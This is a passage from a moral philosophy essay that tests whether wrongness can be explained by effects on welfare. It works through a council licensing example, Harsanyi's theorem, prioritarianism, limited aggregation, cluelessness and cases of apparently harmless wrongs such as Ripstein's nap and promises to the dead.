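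A council that is unsure which weight is right can average the models by how much it trusts each one, instead of picking one row of the table. In Duffy's figures, the average weight for chickens is 0.368 without the neuron model, while the neuron model alone gives 0.0024. If the council put half its trust in the neuron model instead of a ninth, the average would be about 0.185, and the full licence would still lower total welfare by 17 point-years. The licence passes only if the council puts nearly three-quarters of its trust in counting neurons, or doubts the whole method enough to replace it with one that gives much lower weights.

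## Moving from gains and losses to a verdict of wrong

Leaving the hens aside, suppose a council trusts its scores and knows how to compare one resident's points with another's. It still has only a list of gains and losses. To call the full licence wrong, it has to combine them and then decide which results count as wrong.

The simplest method is to add up the gains and losses. A gain of 0.4 for one worker then makes up for losses of 0.1 to each of four neighbours. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took adding for granted, and John Harsanyi gave the first compelling arguments for it in 1955.

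### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's main theorem has two premises. The first is that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. On this theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second premise, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

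Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, which means that it is as good for her as a gamble with probability *a* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. A strawberry is worth *s* to Bob in the same sense. Let V be overall goodness, set at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts, and compare two coin tosses:

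| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has the same chances in both tosses, and so does Bob, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Therefore:

V(apple, strawberry) + 0 = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry)

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, giving Ann an apple is as good as giving her a banana with probability *a*. So V(apple, coconut) = *a* × *w*, where *w* is the value of Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, V(coconut, strawberry) = *s* × *v*, where *v* is the value of Bob getting the banana and Ann the coconut. The value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is therefore the weighted sum *aw* + *sv*.

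Someone who cares about equality should object to treating the tosses as equally good. In the first, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while the second guarantees that one gets something they like and the other gets a coconut. Harsanyi could reply that neither Ann nor Bob has reason to prefer the first toss, so it is hard to say whom that toss would be better for. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the other premise in 1967. If only one of two equally needy people can have a medicine, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to one of them. But expected utility theory implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

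Even if both premises are true, the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. It doesn't determine the weights, though they become equal if we add that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. More seriously, Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure amounts of welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people at 5 have the same total welfare as one at 10 and one at 0, but their total utility is about 4.5 instead of 3.2. The more equal outcome is then better even though Harsanyi's premises hold and total welfare is the same.

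The theorem therefore connects inequality between people with risk in a single life. If a guaranteed welfare of 5 is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of 10 or 0, adding up welfare is correct. If the guaranteed 5 is better for them, gains to the worse off count for more. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that risk neutrality looks implausible at first, since it implies that staking all one's welfare on double or nothing is never a bad bet. They suggest that it may still be the natural choice, because the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk and neutrality is the symmetrical one. This argument is weak, since everyone could equally well be slightly risk-averse.

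In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "amount of welfare" has a precise meaning of its own. It is like saying that one box is "twice the size" of another, which could refer to height or volume. If so, we can decide to measure welfare by utility, and adding it up is then correct. But a council that has already collected satisfaction scores can't just decide that they measure utility. It needs a reason to think that a year at 5 is as good for someone as an even chance of a year at 3 or 7.

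Ng derives an unweighted sum differently, by assuming that people can't notice very small changes and that society should prefer a change if at least half want it and nobody opposes it. The natural unit of welfare is then the smallest change a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that on such a scale, people who notice finer differences gain more from the same improvement. By the same reasoning, they would also lose more from the same harm.

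### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to express this is to add up the logarithms of people's scores instead of the scores themselves. Compared with today, the full licence then gives:

50 × ln(3.4/3) − 300 × ln(7/6.9) ≈ 6.26 − 4.32 = +1.94

The loss of 10 point-years has become a small gain. The table shows the same calculation for every option, along with a weaker form of priority that adds up square roots. The columns use different units, so only the signs and the order are comparable.

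| Option, compared with today | Plain sum | Square roots | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence | −10 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Refusal | −30 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| Day-only licence | +10 | +3.3 | +4.0 |

The order never changes, but whether the full licence is an improvement depends on how much priority the workers get, which the idea of priority doesn't specify. It also depends on where zero is set. If the council added 5 to everyone's score before taking logarithms, the full licence would come out slightly below zero again. Logarithms are also undefined for scores at or below 0, so they can't rank lives like Sam's, which contains only suffering, though other curves can.

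Priority faces a problem even when only one person is involved. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Maria spends next year at a welfare level of 3 or 7. She can arrange in advance either to gain 1 point if she ends up at 3 or to gain 1.5 points if she ends up at 7. The second arrangement has the higher expected gain, 0.75 against 0.5, but the first has the higher expected logarithm of welfare, because ln(4/3) is about 0.29 and ln(8.5/7) is only 0.19. A prioritarian can say that Maria should be cautious about her own welfare, so the first arrangement is better for her. Otherwise, the prioritarian is choosing the worse prospect for the only person affected, which Harsanyi's second premise rules out.

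Prioritarianism and egalitarianism are both welfarist on Ng's definition, but they disagree about changes that harm someone and benefit no one. An egalitarian has to say that blinding a sighted man to make him equal to a blind man would be better in one way, while a prioritarian would count it only as a loss.

But neither view fits the total reading of the welfare test. With logarithms, the full licence is an improvement even though it lowers total welfare, so a prioritarian can't say that acts are wrong because they lower the total. They can say that acts are wrong because of their effects on people's welfare, with losses to the worse off counting for more. This stays close to the welfare test, but the extra weight is a moral judgement and can't be found by measuring welfare.

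### The transmitter room

Adding up gains and losses, even with extra weight for the worse off, sets no limit on what enough small losses can outweigh. In an example of T.M. Scanlon's, an accident in a television transmitter room leaves a technician, Jones, suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him now by interrupting a football match for fifteen minutes, or wait until it ends. Suppose Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare if they waited, and each viewer would lose 0.01 if they interrupted the match. If more than 100,000 people are watching, adding up the losses implies that his colleagues should wait. Even if Jones's loss counted a hundred times as much, the losses of more than ten million viewers would outweigh it.

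Most people think the size of the audience is irrelevant. In 1998 Scanlon explained this by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, so that Jones's objection outweighs each viewer's and the viewers may not combine theirs. But if people can't combine their objections, it is hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers on one rock instead of one stranger on another. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon now calls the ban on combining objections a mistake.

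Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Suppose a rescuer can save either Will, Xena, Yusuf and Zoe or three other people. Will objects to a principle that would let the rescuer save the three. Each of the three has an equally strong reason in favor of it, but the reasons of Xena, Yusuf and Zoe, who would also be saved if the principle were rejected, offset theirs. No reason then remains to oppose Will's own, so he can reasonably reject the principle, and so can the others in his group. The numbers therefore make a difference, even though nobody's objection is stronger because of who else would be saved.

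This approach would let the viewers combine their reasons too, so Scanlon adds that reasons count only when they are relevant to the decision. A television company should consider viewers' enjoyment when it schedules routine maintenance, but not when Jones is in agony. Scanlon has no general account of relevance and says it is broadly a moral question. A contractualist may be able to accept that, but the welfare test can't, because it would need a moral judgement about whose losses count before it could add them up. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also finds that Scanlon's earlier solution fails, and offers a different account of how adding could be justified to each individual.

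### Limited aggregation

Other philosophers set the limit by size, so that a small loss counts only against losses of roughly similar size. On one such view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingers can. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every such view faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the dilemma with an example about hospital wards, in which four lost limbs are as bad as one death and four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia.

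Suppose Ward A contains a dying man and Ward B contains a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The hospital can treat only one ward and chooses A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in B. Some versions of the view now imply that the hospital should treat B, because the five limbs outweigh the death and the thousand fingers outweigh the paraplegia. Hart agrees that this is absurd, since A received more new patients than B, and their injuries are worse.

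Versions that stay with A have a different problem. They favor saving five people's limbs over saving the dying man, and saving a thousand fingers over preventing a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the hospital puts the dying man and the paraplegia cases in one ward and the limb and finger cases in another, these versions favor treating the first ward.

Hart thinks every version has this second problem but that it isn't fatal. A football team can be worse than its opponents in every position and still win, because its players combine well. The comparison shows that a side can be better in every part and still not be better overall. But footballers change how well their teammates play, whereas one patient's injury doesn't make another's more or less serious. The interaction between the patients must therefore be in the moral importance of their claims, which is what the critics find mysterious.

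### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Norcross rejects such limits and accepts that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death. He argues in small steps, first claiming that some large number of mutilations is worse than one death, and that some even larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. The series continues through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is correct and "worse than" is transitive, some vast number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

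To avoid this, someone has to deny either a step or transitivity. Denying the first step means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. Denying transitivity can leave a person with no acceptable choice. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death, then each option is worse than one of the others.

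Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. The benefit of faster driving is convenience. Not knowing who the victims will be makes no moral difference, since a governor who bombed a city to kill its unidentified survivors would be no better than one who first recorded their names. Nor did all the victims accept the risk, since some are children and others die from exhaust fumes without going near a car.

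The comparison is persuasive against the claim that no amount of convenience can outweigh a death. Norcross also accepts killing someone to cure headaches, but the comparison gives less support to that. As Norcross recognises, someone who agrees about the speed limit can still accept a constraint against deliberate killing.

In any case, a limit on adding small losses would probably not help the case for the depot. A neighbour's loss of 0.1 is a quarter of a worker's gain, so it isn't trivial by comparison. Even if it were, ignoring it would be dangerous. Scanlon quotes Parfit's observation that an act may shorten many people's lives by less than a minute each, yet the effects add up when many people act in the same way. If the council dismissed a loss of 0.1 in forty decisions affecting the same neighbours, they could fall from 7 to 3.

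### Drawing the line

Once the council has a total, or a weighted total, it still has to decide at what point an act becomes wrong. A rule that an act is wrong if anyone loses can rule out every option, as in the depot case, and would forbid almost any large policy. Suppose a policy affects 350 people and each has an independent 99% chance of losing nothing. The chance that none of them loses is 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 3%.

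Calling an act wrong only if the total falls below today's level is too permissive. Suppose the day-only licence could require silent engines that cost nothing and would raise its total from +10 to +40. A council that left out this requirement would still produce a gain of 10, so by this standard it would do nothing wrong, even though it gave up 30 point-years for no reason.

Maximising corrects this by requiring the best available option. But it classes an option that falls short by a tenth of a point as wrong, along with a massacre. A maximiser can answer that wrongness comes in degrees, measured by how far an act falls short of the best. On the original figures, the full licence falls short by 20 point-years and refusal by 40, so refusal is the more serious wrong.

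Michael Slote defended a looser rule, known as satisficing, in the 1980s. It permits an act if its results are good enough, even if they aren't the best. If the council set the threshold at +8, the day-only licence would pass with or without the silent engines. The rule therefore allows people to prevent a better outcome for no reason, a weakness Ben Bradley pointed out in 2006. A satisficer could permit less than the best only when the best would require a sacrifice from the agent. The council would then have to require the engines, but the rule would depend on who makes the sacrifice as well as on how good the results are.

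Mill connected wrongness with punishment instead. In *Utilitarianism*, he says that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to suffer for it, whether through the law, other people's disapproval or their own conscience. An act can therefore be less than the best without being wrong. If blaming people for small shortfalls would make them anxious and resentful without improving what they do, those shortfalls aren't wrong. But the verdict then depends on the effects of blame. A tyrant who becomes more violent whenever anybody criticises him would do nothing wrong, if even private guilt made him worse. Mill could say that the tyrant deserves blame whether or not it does any good, but then the test of wrongness would be desert rather than welfare.

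Norcross proposes that we stop trying to draw a line between right and wrong actions. A doctor who travels to a remote village to fight an epidemic seems to do more than duty requires, but for a maximiser, staying at home is wrong if going is best. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006) concludes that there are no moral demands at all. Going is better than staying, so the doctor has a reason to go. *Morality by Degrees* (2020) allows that simple commands may still be useful, because many people find them easier to follow than reasons of varying strength.

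Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that there is nothing wrong with deriving an absolute category from something that comes in degrees, and that Norcross hasn't shown that every threshold must be arbitrary. This seems right, since a fairground can have a good reason to set a minimum height for a ride even though height comes in degrees. *Is Norcross Right about Right* (2025) also finds the arguments against maximising and satisficing unpersuasive.

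The scalar view gives the council much of what it needs, since it ranks the three options and measures the differences between them. But it abandons the welfare test as an account of wrongness. If a neighbour asked whether the council had wronged her, she would learn only that it could have done better by 20 points, and she might reasonably think this doesn't answer her question.

### Does maximising demand too much?

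Suppose Leila can raise a stranger's welfare by 3 point-years by giving up 1 of her own. On a maximising view, it is wrong for her not to, and she will probably have the same opportunity tomorrow. She would have to go on giving until a further gift lowered her welfare by as much as it raised anyone else's. Most people think this would be admirable but that morality can't require it.

One reply is that the objection considers only the people who would have to give. Scanlon points out that we should also ask whether those who need help have sufficient reason to accept what will happen to them without it. If Leila keeps her 1 point-year, the stranger goes without 3. A morality that allows this is also demanding, but the burden falls on the stranger. The reply weakens the objection but does not remove it, because many people think bearing a misfortune differs from having a duty to give something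 up.

Samuel Scheffler suggested in 1982 that people may give extra weight to their own interests. If Leila may weight her own welfare five times as heavily as a stranger's, she need not give up 1 point-year so that a stranger can gain 3, but she must give it up if the stranger would gain 6. This matches ordinary judgements fairly well, though nobody has a convincing way to choose the weight.

Liam Murphy argues that people have to do only what would be required of them if everyone did their share. Most of Leila's burden comes from other people's failure to help, so her share would be much smaller. But suppose two children are drowning, two adults are on the bank, and one adult walks away. The other has done her fair share once she saves one child, but it is hard to believe she may leave the second to drown when saving him would be easy.

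Scanlon discusses another example from Parfit, in which Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life while White gained many more. Scanlon thinks that Grey may keep the organ, because if people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more, nobody could count on keeping one. White might soon have to pass the organ to someone else. A utilitarian can use this argument too, since security is good for people. But the argument supports a general rule against demanding organs. If one private donation would threaten nobody's security, the welfare test applied to that act alone still implies that Grey should donate.

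Part of the burden comes from treating help as a series of separate rescues. Someone who walks past a dangerous pond every day might have to save many children. Scanlon observes that she could also press for a fence or a lifeguard, which may burden her less and protect the children better.

### Three drugs

All the totals so far assume that the council knows what will happen. Frank Jackson's 1991 example of a doctor with three drugs shows why this assumption matters. In a version with numbers, drug A will certainly bring the patient to 70. One of drugs B and C will bring the patient to 100 and the other to 0, and the doctor cannot find out which.

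If wrongness depends on actual results, giving A is certainly wrong, because one of the other drugs would have been better. The doctor knows this, yet A is obviously the drug to give. B and C each have an expected welfare of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is lower than A's, so A is the right choice under a test based on expected welfare.

Someone who judges acts by actual results can again say that a criterion isn't a decision procedure. But people who use a rule of thumb normally hope it will lead them to the right act, and here the doctor should choose an act she knows isn't right by the standard of actual results. It seems better to use actual welfare to judge which drug it would have been best to give, and expected welfare to judge whether the doctor acted wrongly in giving the one she did. If she gives B, she is reckless even if the patient happens to recover completely.

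The probabilities should come from the evidence that she could reasonably have obtained. If they came from her own beliefs, a doctor could excuse a harmful choice by never having read the patient's notes. The verdict also depends on the attitude to risk, which Harsanyi's theorem connects with inequality. If a test showed that B had an 80% chance of being the cure, its expected welfare would be 80, which is higher than A's 70. But if we took the square root of each welfare level before calculating the expected value, A would still rank higher, by about 8.4 to 8.

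In the licence example, the depot was certain to open elsewhere if the council refused. If the probability of this is instead *p*, and nothing changes when no depot opens, the expected change from refusing is −30*p*. Refusing is then better than the full licence if *p* is below one third, but the day-only licence is still the best of the three.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

A larger problem is that the effects of an act don't stop after a year. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Most acts can have enormous unforeseeable consequences because, like opening the depot, they affect which children are born. If these consequences are far larger than the foreseeable ones, the council apparently has no idea which option will be best.

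If wrongness depends on expected welfare, one can reply that refusing the licence might lead to a future tyrant just as easily as granting it. The council has no reason to think that either is more likely, so these possibilities cancel out in the calculation and the foreseeable effects decide the verdict. Lenman doubts that a lack of evidence entitles anyone to assign equal probabilities, but the symmetry seems enough to justify doing so for accidents of conception.

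In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for such cases but argues that it fails when there are specific reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, which could help or harm later generations through its economy, its politics and its environment. These effects don't mirror each other, and nobody knows how to weigh them. If the foreseeable effects of an act are worth +20, and reasonable estimates of its long-run effects run from −1,000 to +1,000, the total lies between −980 and +1,020.

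Andreas Mogensen took the argument further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) by considering a rule that permits an option unless another is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. If long-run effects are as hard to assess as Greaves suggests, the rule may permit giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria. A maximising test would then forbid almost nothing, which is odd for a theory usually criticised for demanding too much.

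One could insist on a single best estimate, even a very uncertain one. The midpoint of the long-run effects here is zero, so the act would come out at +20. But small changes to the estimate would reverse the verdict, and it is hard to see why a number close to a guess should make an act wrong. Defenders of the test also rightly point out that every plausible theory gives some weight to consequences and so has a version of the problem. A theory that also includes duties to keep promises or not to kill, though, still provides some basis for a verdict when the consequences are unclear.

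More recently, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) that we set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The council would count the workers and the neighbours and leave out their great-grandchildren. This makes the test usable again and fits how people make such decisions. But it is hard to justify if everyone's welfare matters equally, because the people the council leaves out may vastly outnumber those it counts.

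## Wrongs that seem to leave no one worse off

Philosophers have described many acts that seem wrong even though they leave nobody worse off. If even one of these acts really is wrong, an act can be wrong without lowering anyone's welfare.

When an act seems wrong but appears to leave no one worse off, a welfarist can identify a loss that the description of the case omits, argue that the act was risky or belongs to a harmful practice, or deny that it was wrong and explain why it seems so. These answers work much better in some cases than in others.

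### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that Mill's harm principle, which lets the state use force against people only to prevent harm to others, does not cover a familiar kind of wrong. In his best-known example, he lets himself into your house while you are out, using burglar's keys that do no damage, and takes a nap in your bed. He wears a hairnet and clean pyjamas and leaves everything as he found it. Suppose you never find out.

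Hedonism implies that you lose nothing. A desire theory implies that you lose something if you want strangers to stay out of your bed, and a list theorist could count control over one's home as a good. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, is sympathetic to the idea that people have an interest in such control, but suspects that our confidence about harmless wrongs doesn't depend on finding a loss in every case. That seems right, because Ripstein should have asked even if you are so easy-going that you would happily have lent him the bed.

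Any loss also seems too small to explain the wrong. Fornaroli, in *The moral magic problem in theories of rights*, finds it puzzling that people can wrong each other by frustrating trivial interests, as they seem to when they violate many conventional rights. Suppose you lose 0.001 point-years by losing control, and the intruder, who hasn't slept for two days, gains 0.002. On the total reading, he does nothing wrong. A welfarist could raise the value of control until the nap counts as wrong, but they would then be choosing the numbers to fit the verdict.

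The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that we harm people whenever we deny them what we owe them. On that definition Ripstein harms you, since he owed it to you to stay out. But if harm is defined by what people are owed, it can't explain what they are owed, as with Robin's golf clubs. Tahzib makes this point in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) reports a similar complaint from critics of the harm principle, who say that once its defenders appeal to people's sovereignty over their own lives, the idea of harm is no longer needed.

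David Owens tries to find the missing interest in morality itself. He thinks people have an interest in its being wrong for others to use their property without permission, separate from any interest in controlling it. Healey compares this to saying that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an "interest" in his not singing. That explains nothing unless one can show how the song makes the person's life go worse. Owens also holds that such interests create wrongs only where a social convention recognises them. It follows that any wrongness rape has apart from the harm it causes depends on convention, which Healey finds very hard to believe.

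The appeal to risk works better, at least for real intruders. If there is a 1% chance that you will come home early and get a fright that reduces your welfare by 0.5 point-years, your expected loss is 0.005 point-years, more than the intruder gains. But this answer fails if he knows that you are abroad and nobody else has a key.

He might still be taking part in a practice that does harm. *Harm Principles*, an essay on what the state may criminalise, makes a similar point about battery, which in English law includes many unwanted touches that hurt nobody. If the law allowed the harmless ones, more people would touch others in ways they believed were harmless, and some would misjudge or start a fight. This is a good reason to ban all unwanted touching, and a similar argument supports a ban on all trespass. But the essay distinguishes the effects of a ban from those of the acts it covers, and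 a ban on trespass can prevent harm even if this nap did none.

The intruder might even leave you much better off than if he had stayed away. Suppose he notices a burst pipe and turns off the water, saving your house from a flood. You might thank him and still think he owes you an explanation for being in your bed.

### The unseen watcher

In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), James Rachels imagines a Peeping Tom who secretly photographs a woman through her window. He never shows anyone the pictures, and she never finds out. The only effect on anyone's experience is that he enjoys himself, so a hedonist who adds up welfare has to count his act as an improvement.

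A desire theorist can answer this case better than the case of the nap. Most people strongly want strangers not to watch them undress, and this is plainly a desire about their own lives. But total welfare can still rise if Tom shares the pictures with enough people who enjoy them, as it can when a crowd enjoys a man's humiliation. A larger audience, however, seems to make the wrong worse.

An act can also be wrong whether or not the person affected has a desire about it. A patient may never have thought about whether students should practise examinations on her while she is under anaesthetic. If she has no desire about it and nothing goes wrong, she loses nothing according to a desire theory, but the doctors still ought to ask her first.

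John Gardner and Stephen Shute's *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000) discusses a case in which a man rapes an unconscious woman who never learns of it. Almost everyone would agree that he did something wrong. A list theorist can say, with some plausibility, that control over one's own body is so large a part of welfare that the woman suffers a terrible loss without knowing it. If that loss outweighs whatever pleasure the rapist gets, the welfare test correctly counts the rape as wrong. But it's hard to explain why the loss is so large without mentioning that nobody may do this to her.

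### Wronging people without harming them

Healey discusses what Owens calls the injury hypothesis, the claim that an act wrongs someone because it goes against some interest of theirs. Harming people means making them worse off, while wronging them means giving them a complaint, typically one that calls for an apology. The two often occur together, but *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) starts from the point that we can harm others without wronging them. For example, a café might open across the road from another and take half its customers.

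A welfarist will find it harder to accept that an act can wrong someone without harming them. In one case from Bowen (2022), *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, a flight attendant who dislikes a passenger refuses to let her board, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on it. In another, a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, and the gun doesn't fire. Neither victim ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise, but both seem to have been wronged.

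A test based on expected welfare handles both cases. The attendant had no reason to expect a crash, so he could expect only to inconvenience the passenger by refusing to let her board. If the housemate would lose 240 point-years by dying and one of the gun's six chambers is loaded, the expected loss is 40 point-years. Bowen denies that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, but the test doesn't depend on whether it is.

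In Bowen's third and more difficult case, a hitman kills someone while a second hitman waits nearby, ready to kill the victim at once if the first fails. Suppose the first hitman knows this and can't prevent it. Then the killing leaves the victim no worse off, even in expectation. Bowen mentions a more realistic version in which several factories pollute the same river and the waste from any one would be enough to do the damage. Each owner could truthfully say that the people downstream would be no better off if only that factory closed. Feit's account, on which several events can together harm someone, covers the factories but not the hitmen, because only one hitman shoots.

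Bowen proposes that a person has a right against an act only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been in some situation that could easily have come about, even if that isn't what would have happened without the act. The second hitman could easily have stayed at home, so the victim can have a right against the first. This condition keeps a connection between welfare and wrongs, but a welfarist who accepts it can no longer say that the killing is wrong because it lowered the victim's welfare, since in the actual circumstances it didn't.

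Healey also thinks welfare can explain a wrong indirectly, by helping to explain the rule that the wrongdoer breaks. For example, your interest in privacy may justify a rule against entering your home uninvited, and someone who breaks that rule wrongs you whether or not they set back that interest on this occasion.

Nicolas Cornell's *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025) argues that you can wrong someone without violating their rights. If so, harmless wrongs may not all be rights violations. According to Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, the book attributes the opposing view to Ripstein and Owens, among others. In one of Cornell's examples, which Sandy Steel discusses in a review for Jotwell (December 2025), your co-worker lies to a customer he dislikes, saying that a closed bridge has reopened. You overhear him. Later you have an asthma attack, drive to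 the bridge on your way to hospital and find it shut. Cornell thinks the co-worker wrongs you, since you could reasonably resent what he did and expect an apology, but doesn't violate your rights, because he had no way of taking you into account. Steel suggests that everyone may have a right not to suffer serious distress as a result of a lie.

This example gives the welfarist some help, because you would have no complaint if you had never needed the bridge. Cornell has another example that helps less, in which a roofer promises that a new roof will last twenty years, and it fails the next winter. Even if he replaces it and pays for all the damage, Cornell says, he still owes you an apology. The wrong may therefore remain after full compensation has removed the loss. Steel suspects that people blame the roofer because a roof that fails so soon was probably badly built. If he did excellent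 work and the roof failed after ten years because of a flaw nobody could have detected, Steel thinks he should feel regret, but not guilt.

Philosophers also disagree about who counts as the victim of a wrong. Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, argues that neither interests, rights nor attitudes of disregard can explain who does. So the failure of the injury hypothesis doesn't by itself show that a theory of rights is correct.

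### Promises to the dead

The Australian utilitarian J.J.C. Smart described two men on a desert island, one of whom is dying. The dying man gets the other to promise to give his hoard of gold to a jockey club. The survivor returns home but gives the gold instead to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's trust. Smart thought the survivor did the right thing.

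The jockey club does lose something in that case. To remove that loss, suppose a daughter promises her dying father that she will visit his grave every week, and she never goes. A hedonist finds no loss here, but a desire theorist can say that his life went worse because something he wanted never happened. George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the loss belongs to the father while he was alive, because he was already a man whose daughter was going to break her promise, though nobody knew it. This avoids the strange idea that he becomes worse off after he has died.

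Even if Pitcher is right, the father's wish for visitors goes unsatisfied whether or not she promised to come, yet the promise seems to make a large moral difference. He may also have wanted her to keep her word, but that adds only one more frustrated desire, and he may have cared much more about the visits.

The appeal to a practice explains why such promises are useful. They comfort dying people, which they could not do if everyone expected survivors to break them. But a secret breach doesn't make them any less comforting. Smart's own answer, that breaking the promise isn't wrong, is easier to accept here than in the case of the watcher. People who have learned to keep promises will feel uneasy about breaking one even when keeping it does no good, and many would forgive the daughter if the cemetery were a long way off.

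### One more hosepipe

Suppose a town bans hosepipes during a drought, and one resident secretly waters his garden at night. The reservoir is so large that the water he uses makes no noticeable difference. His neighbours, whose lawns are dying, would say that he is taking advantage of them. The principle behind their complaint, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart stated in 1955, is that people who restrict their freedom for a joint purpose have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit.

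The appeal to risk can be powerful here. Suppose the resident gains 0.002 point-years from watering his garden, but has a 1 in 50,000 chance of pushing the reservoir below the level at which the town cuts off the supply. If 20,000 people would each lose 0.01 point-years in a cutoff, the expected loss is 200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.004 point-years. This is more than he gains, so he acts wrongly. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that many apparently harmless contributions work like this. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average the purchase adds one chicken to the order.

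Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains contain so much waste and spare stock that one customer's chance of making a difference may be far lower. The reservoir could likewise have so much spare water that the chance is only one in a million, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.0002. The test then implies that the resident does nothing wrong by using his hosepipe, although his neighbours' complaint would be just as strong. On the maximising version of the test, he would act wrongly by obeying the ban if using the hosepipe is the best thing he can do.

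In other cases the loss is real but too small to notice. Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each want to steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. To ease their consciences, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can tell the difference one bean makes, but all the bowls end up empty. If no missing bean counted as a loss, the total loss would be zero, although a hundred people have gone hungry. So at least some of the beans must matter, and the welfarist is right to look for a loss that nobody notices. This argument doesn't help with the hosepipe case if the reservoir's level affects no one until it reaches the cut-off.

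### The last murderer and the last man

In 1797 Immanuel Kant wrote that if the people of an island decided to separate and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in prison. The execution would give the murderer what he deserved, but it wouldn't deter anyone on the island, because the society would no longer exist. On the welfare test, sparing him is permissible, and executing him is wrong if his remaining life would be good.

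If the victims have no relatives and the island will soon be empty, the welfarist can't point to hidden losses among relatives, or argue that threats of punishment work only if people expect the state to carry them out. But the welfarist doesn't need either answer, because many people think Kant was mistaken. A desire to punish wrongdoers is useful in most societies, so it wouldn't be surprising if people felt it even when punishment did no good. In a 2002 study by Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson, the sentences people chose depended heavily on the seriousness of the crime and hardly at all on how far the punishment would deter others.

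A milder belief in desert is harder to dismiss. Suppose you can give a pleasant day out to either a retired torturer who feels no remorse or an ordinary pensioner, and both would enjoy it equally. The welfare test gives no reason to prefer either. Most people would choose the pensioner without hesitation and think badly of someone who tossed a coin.

Richard Routley's "last man" case, from a 1973 paper on environmental ethics, raises a different difficulty. The only human survivor of a catastrophe sets about destroying every living thing, painlessly if it can feel. The welfarist can point to the good years the animals would otherwise have had, so suppose that no animals are left and he destroys only plants.

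McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, argue that an organism is harmed when damage to its body or surroundings impairs its ability to meet its needs, whether or not it is conscious. On this account, plants can be harmed, so the last man harms the trees. But they hold that meeting an organism's needs, though good *for* it, typically doesn't matter *to* it. The welfare test counts only sentient beings, so it would have to change to include such harms.

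The appeal to risk is stronger than it looks, because sentient animals could evolve again over hundreds of millions of years. A small chance of so many lives might be a reason to leave the plants alone, although those lives could also be miserable. If the sun is about to destroy the Earth, this reason disappears. The welfarist can then say that we are judging the man's character. Someone who enjoys burning down forests would be a bad neighbour, and we find it hard to set this aside even when no one else is left.

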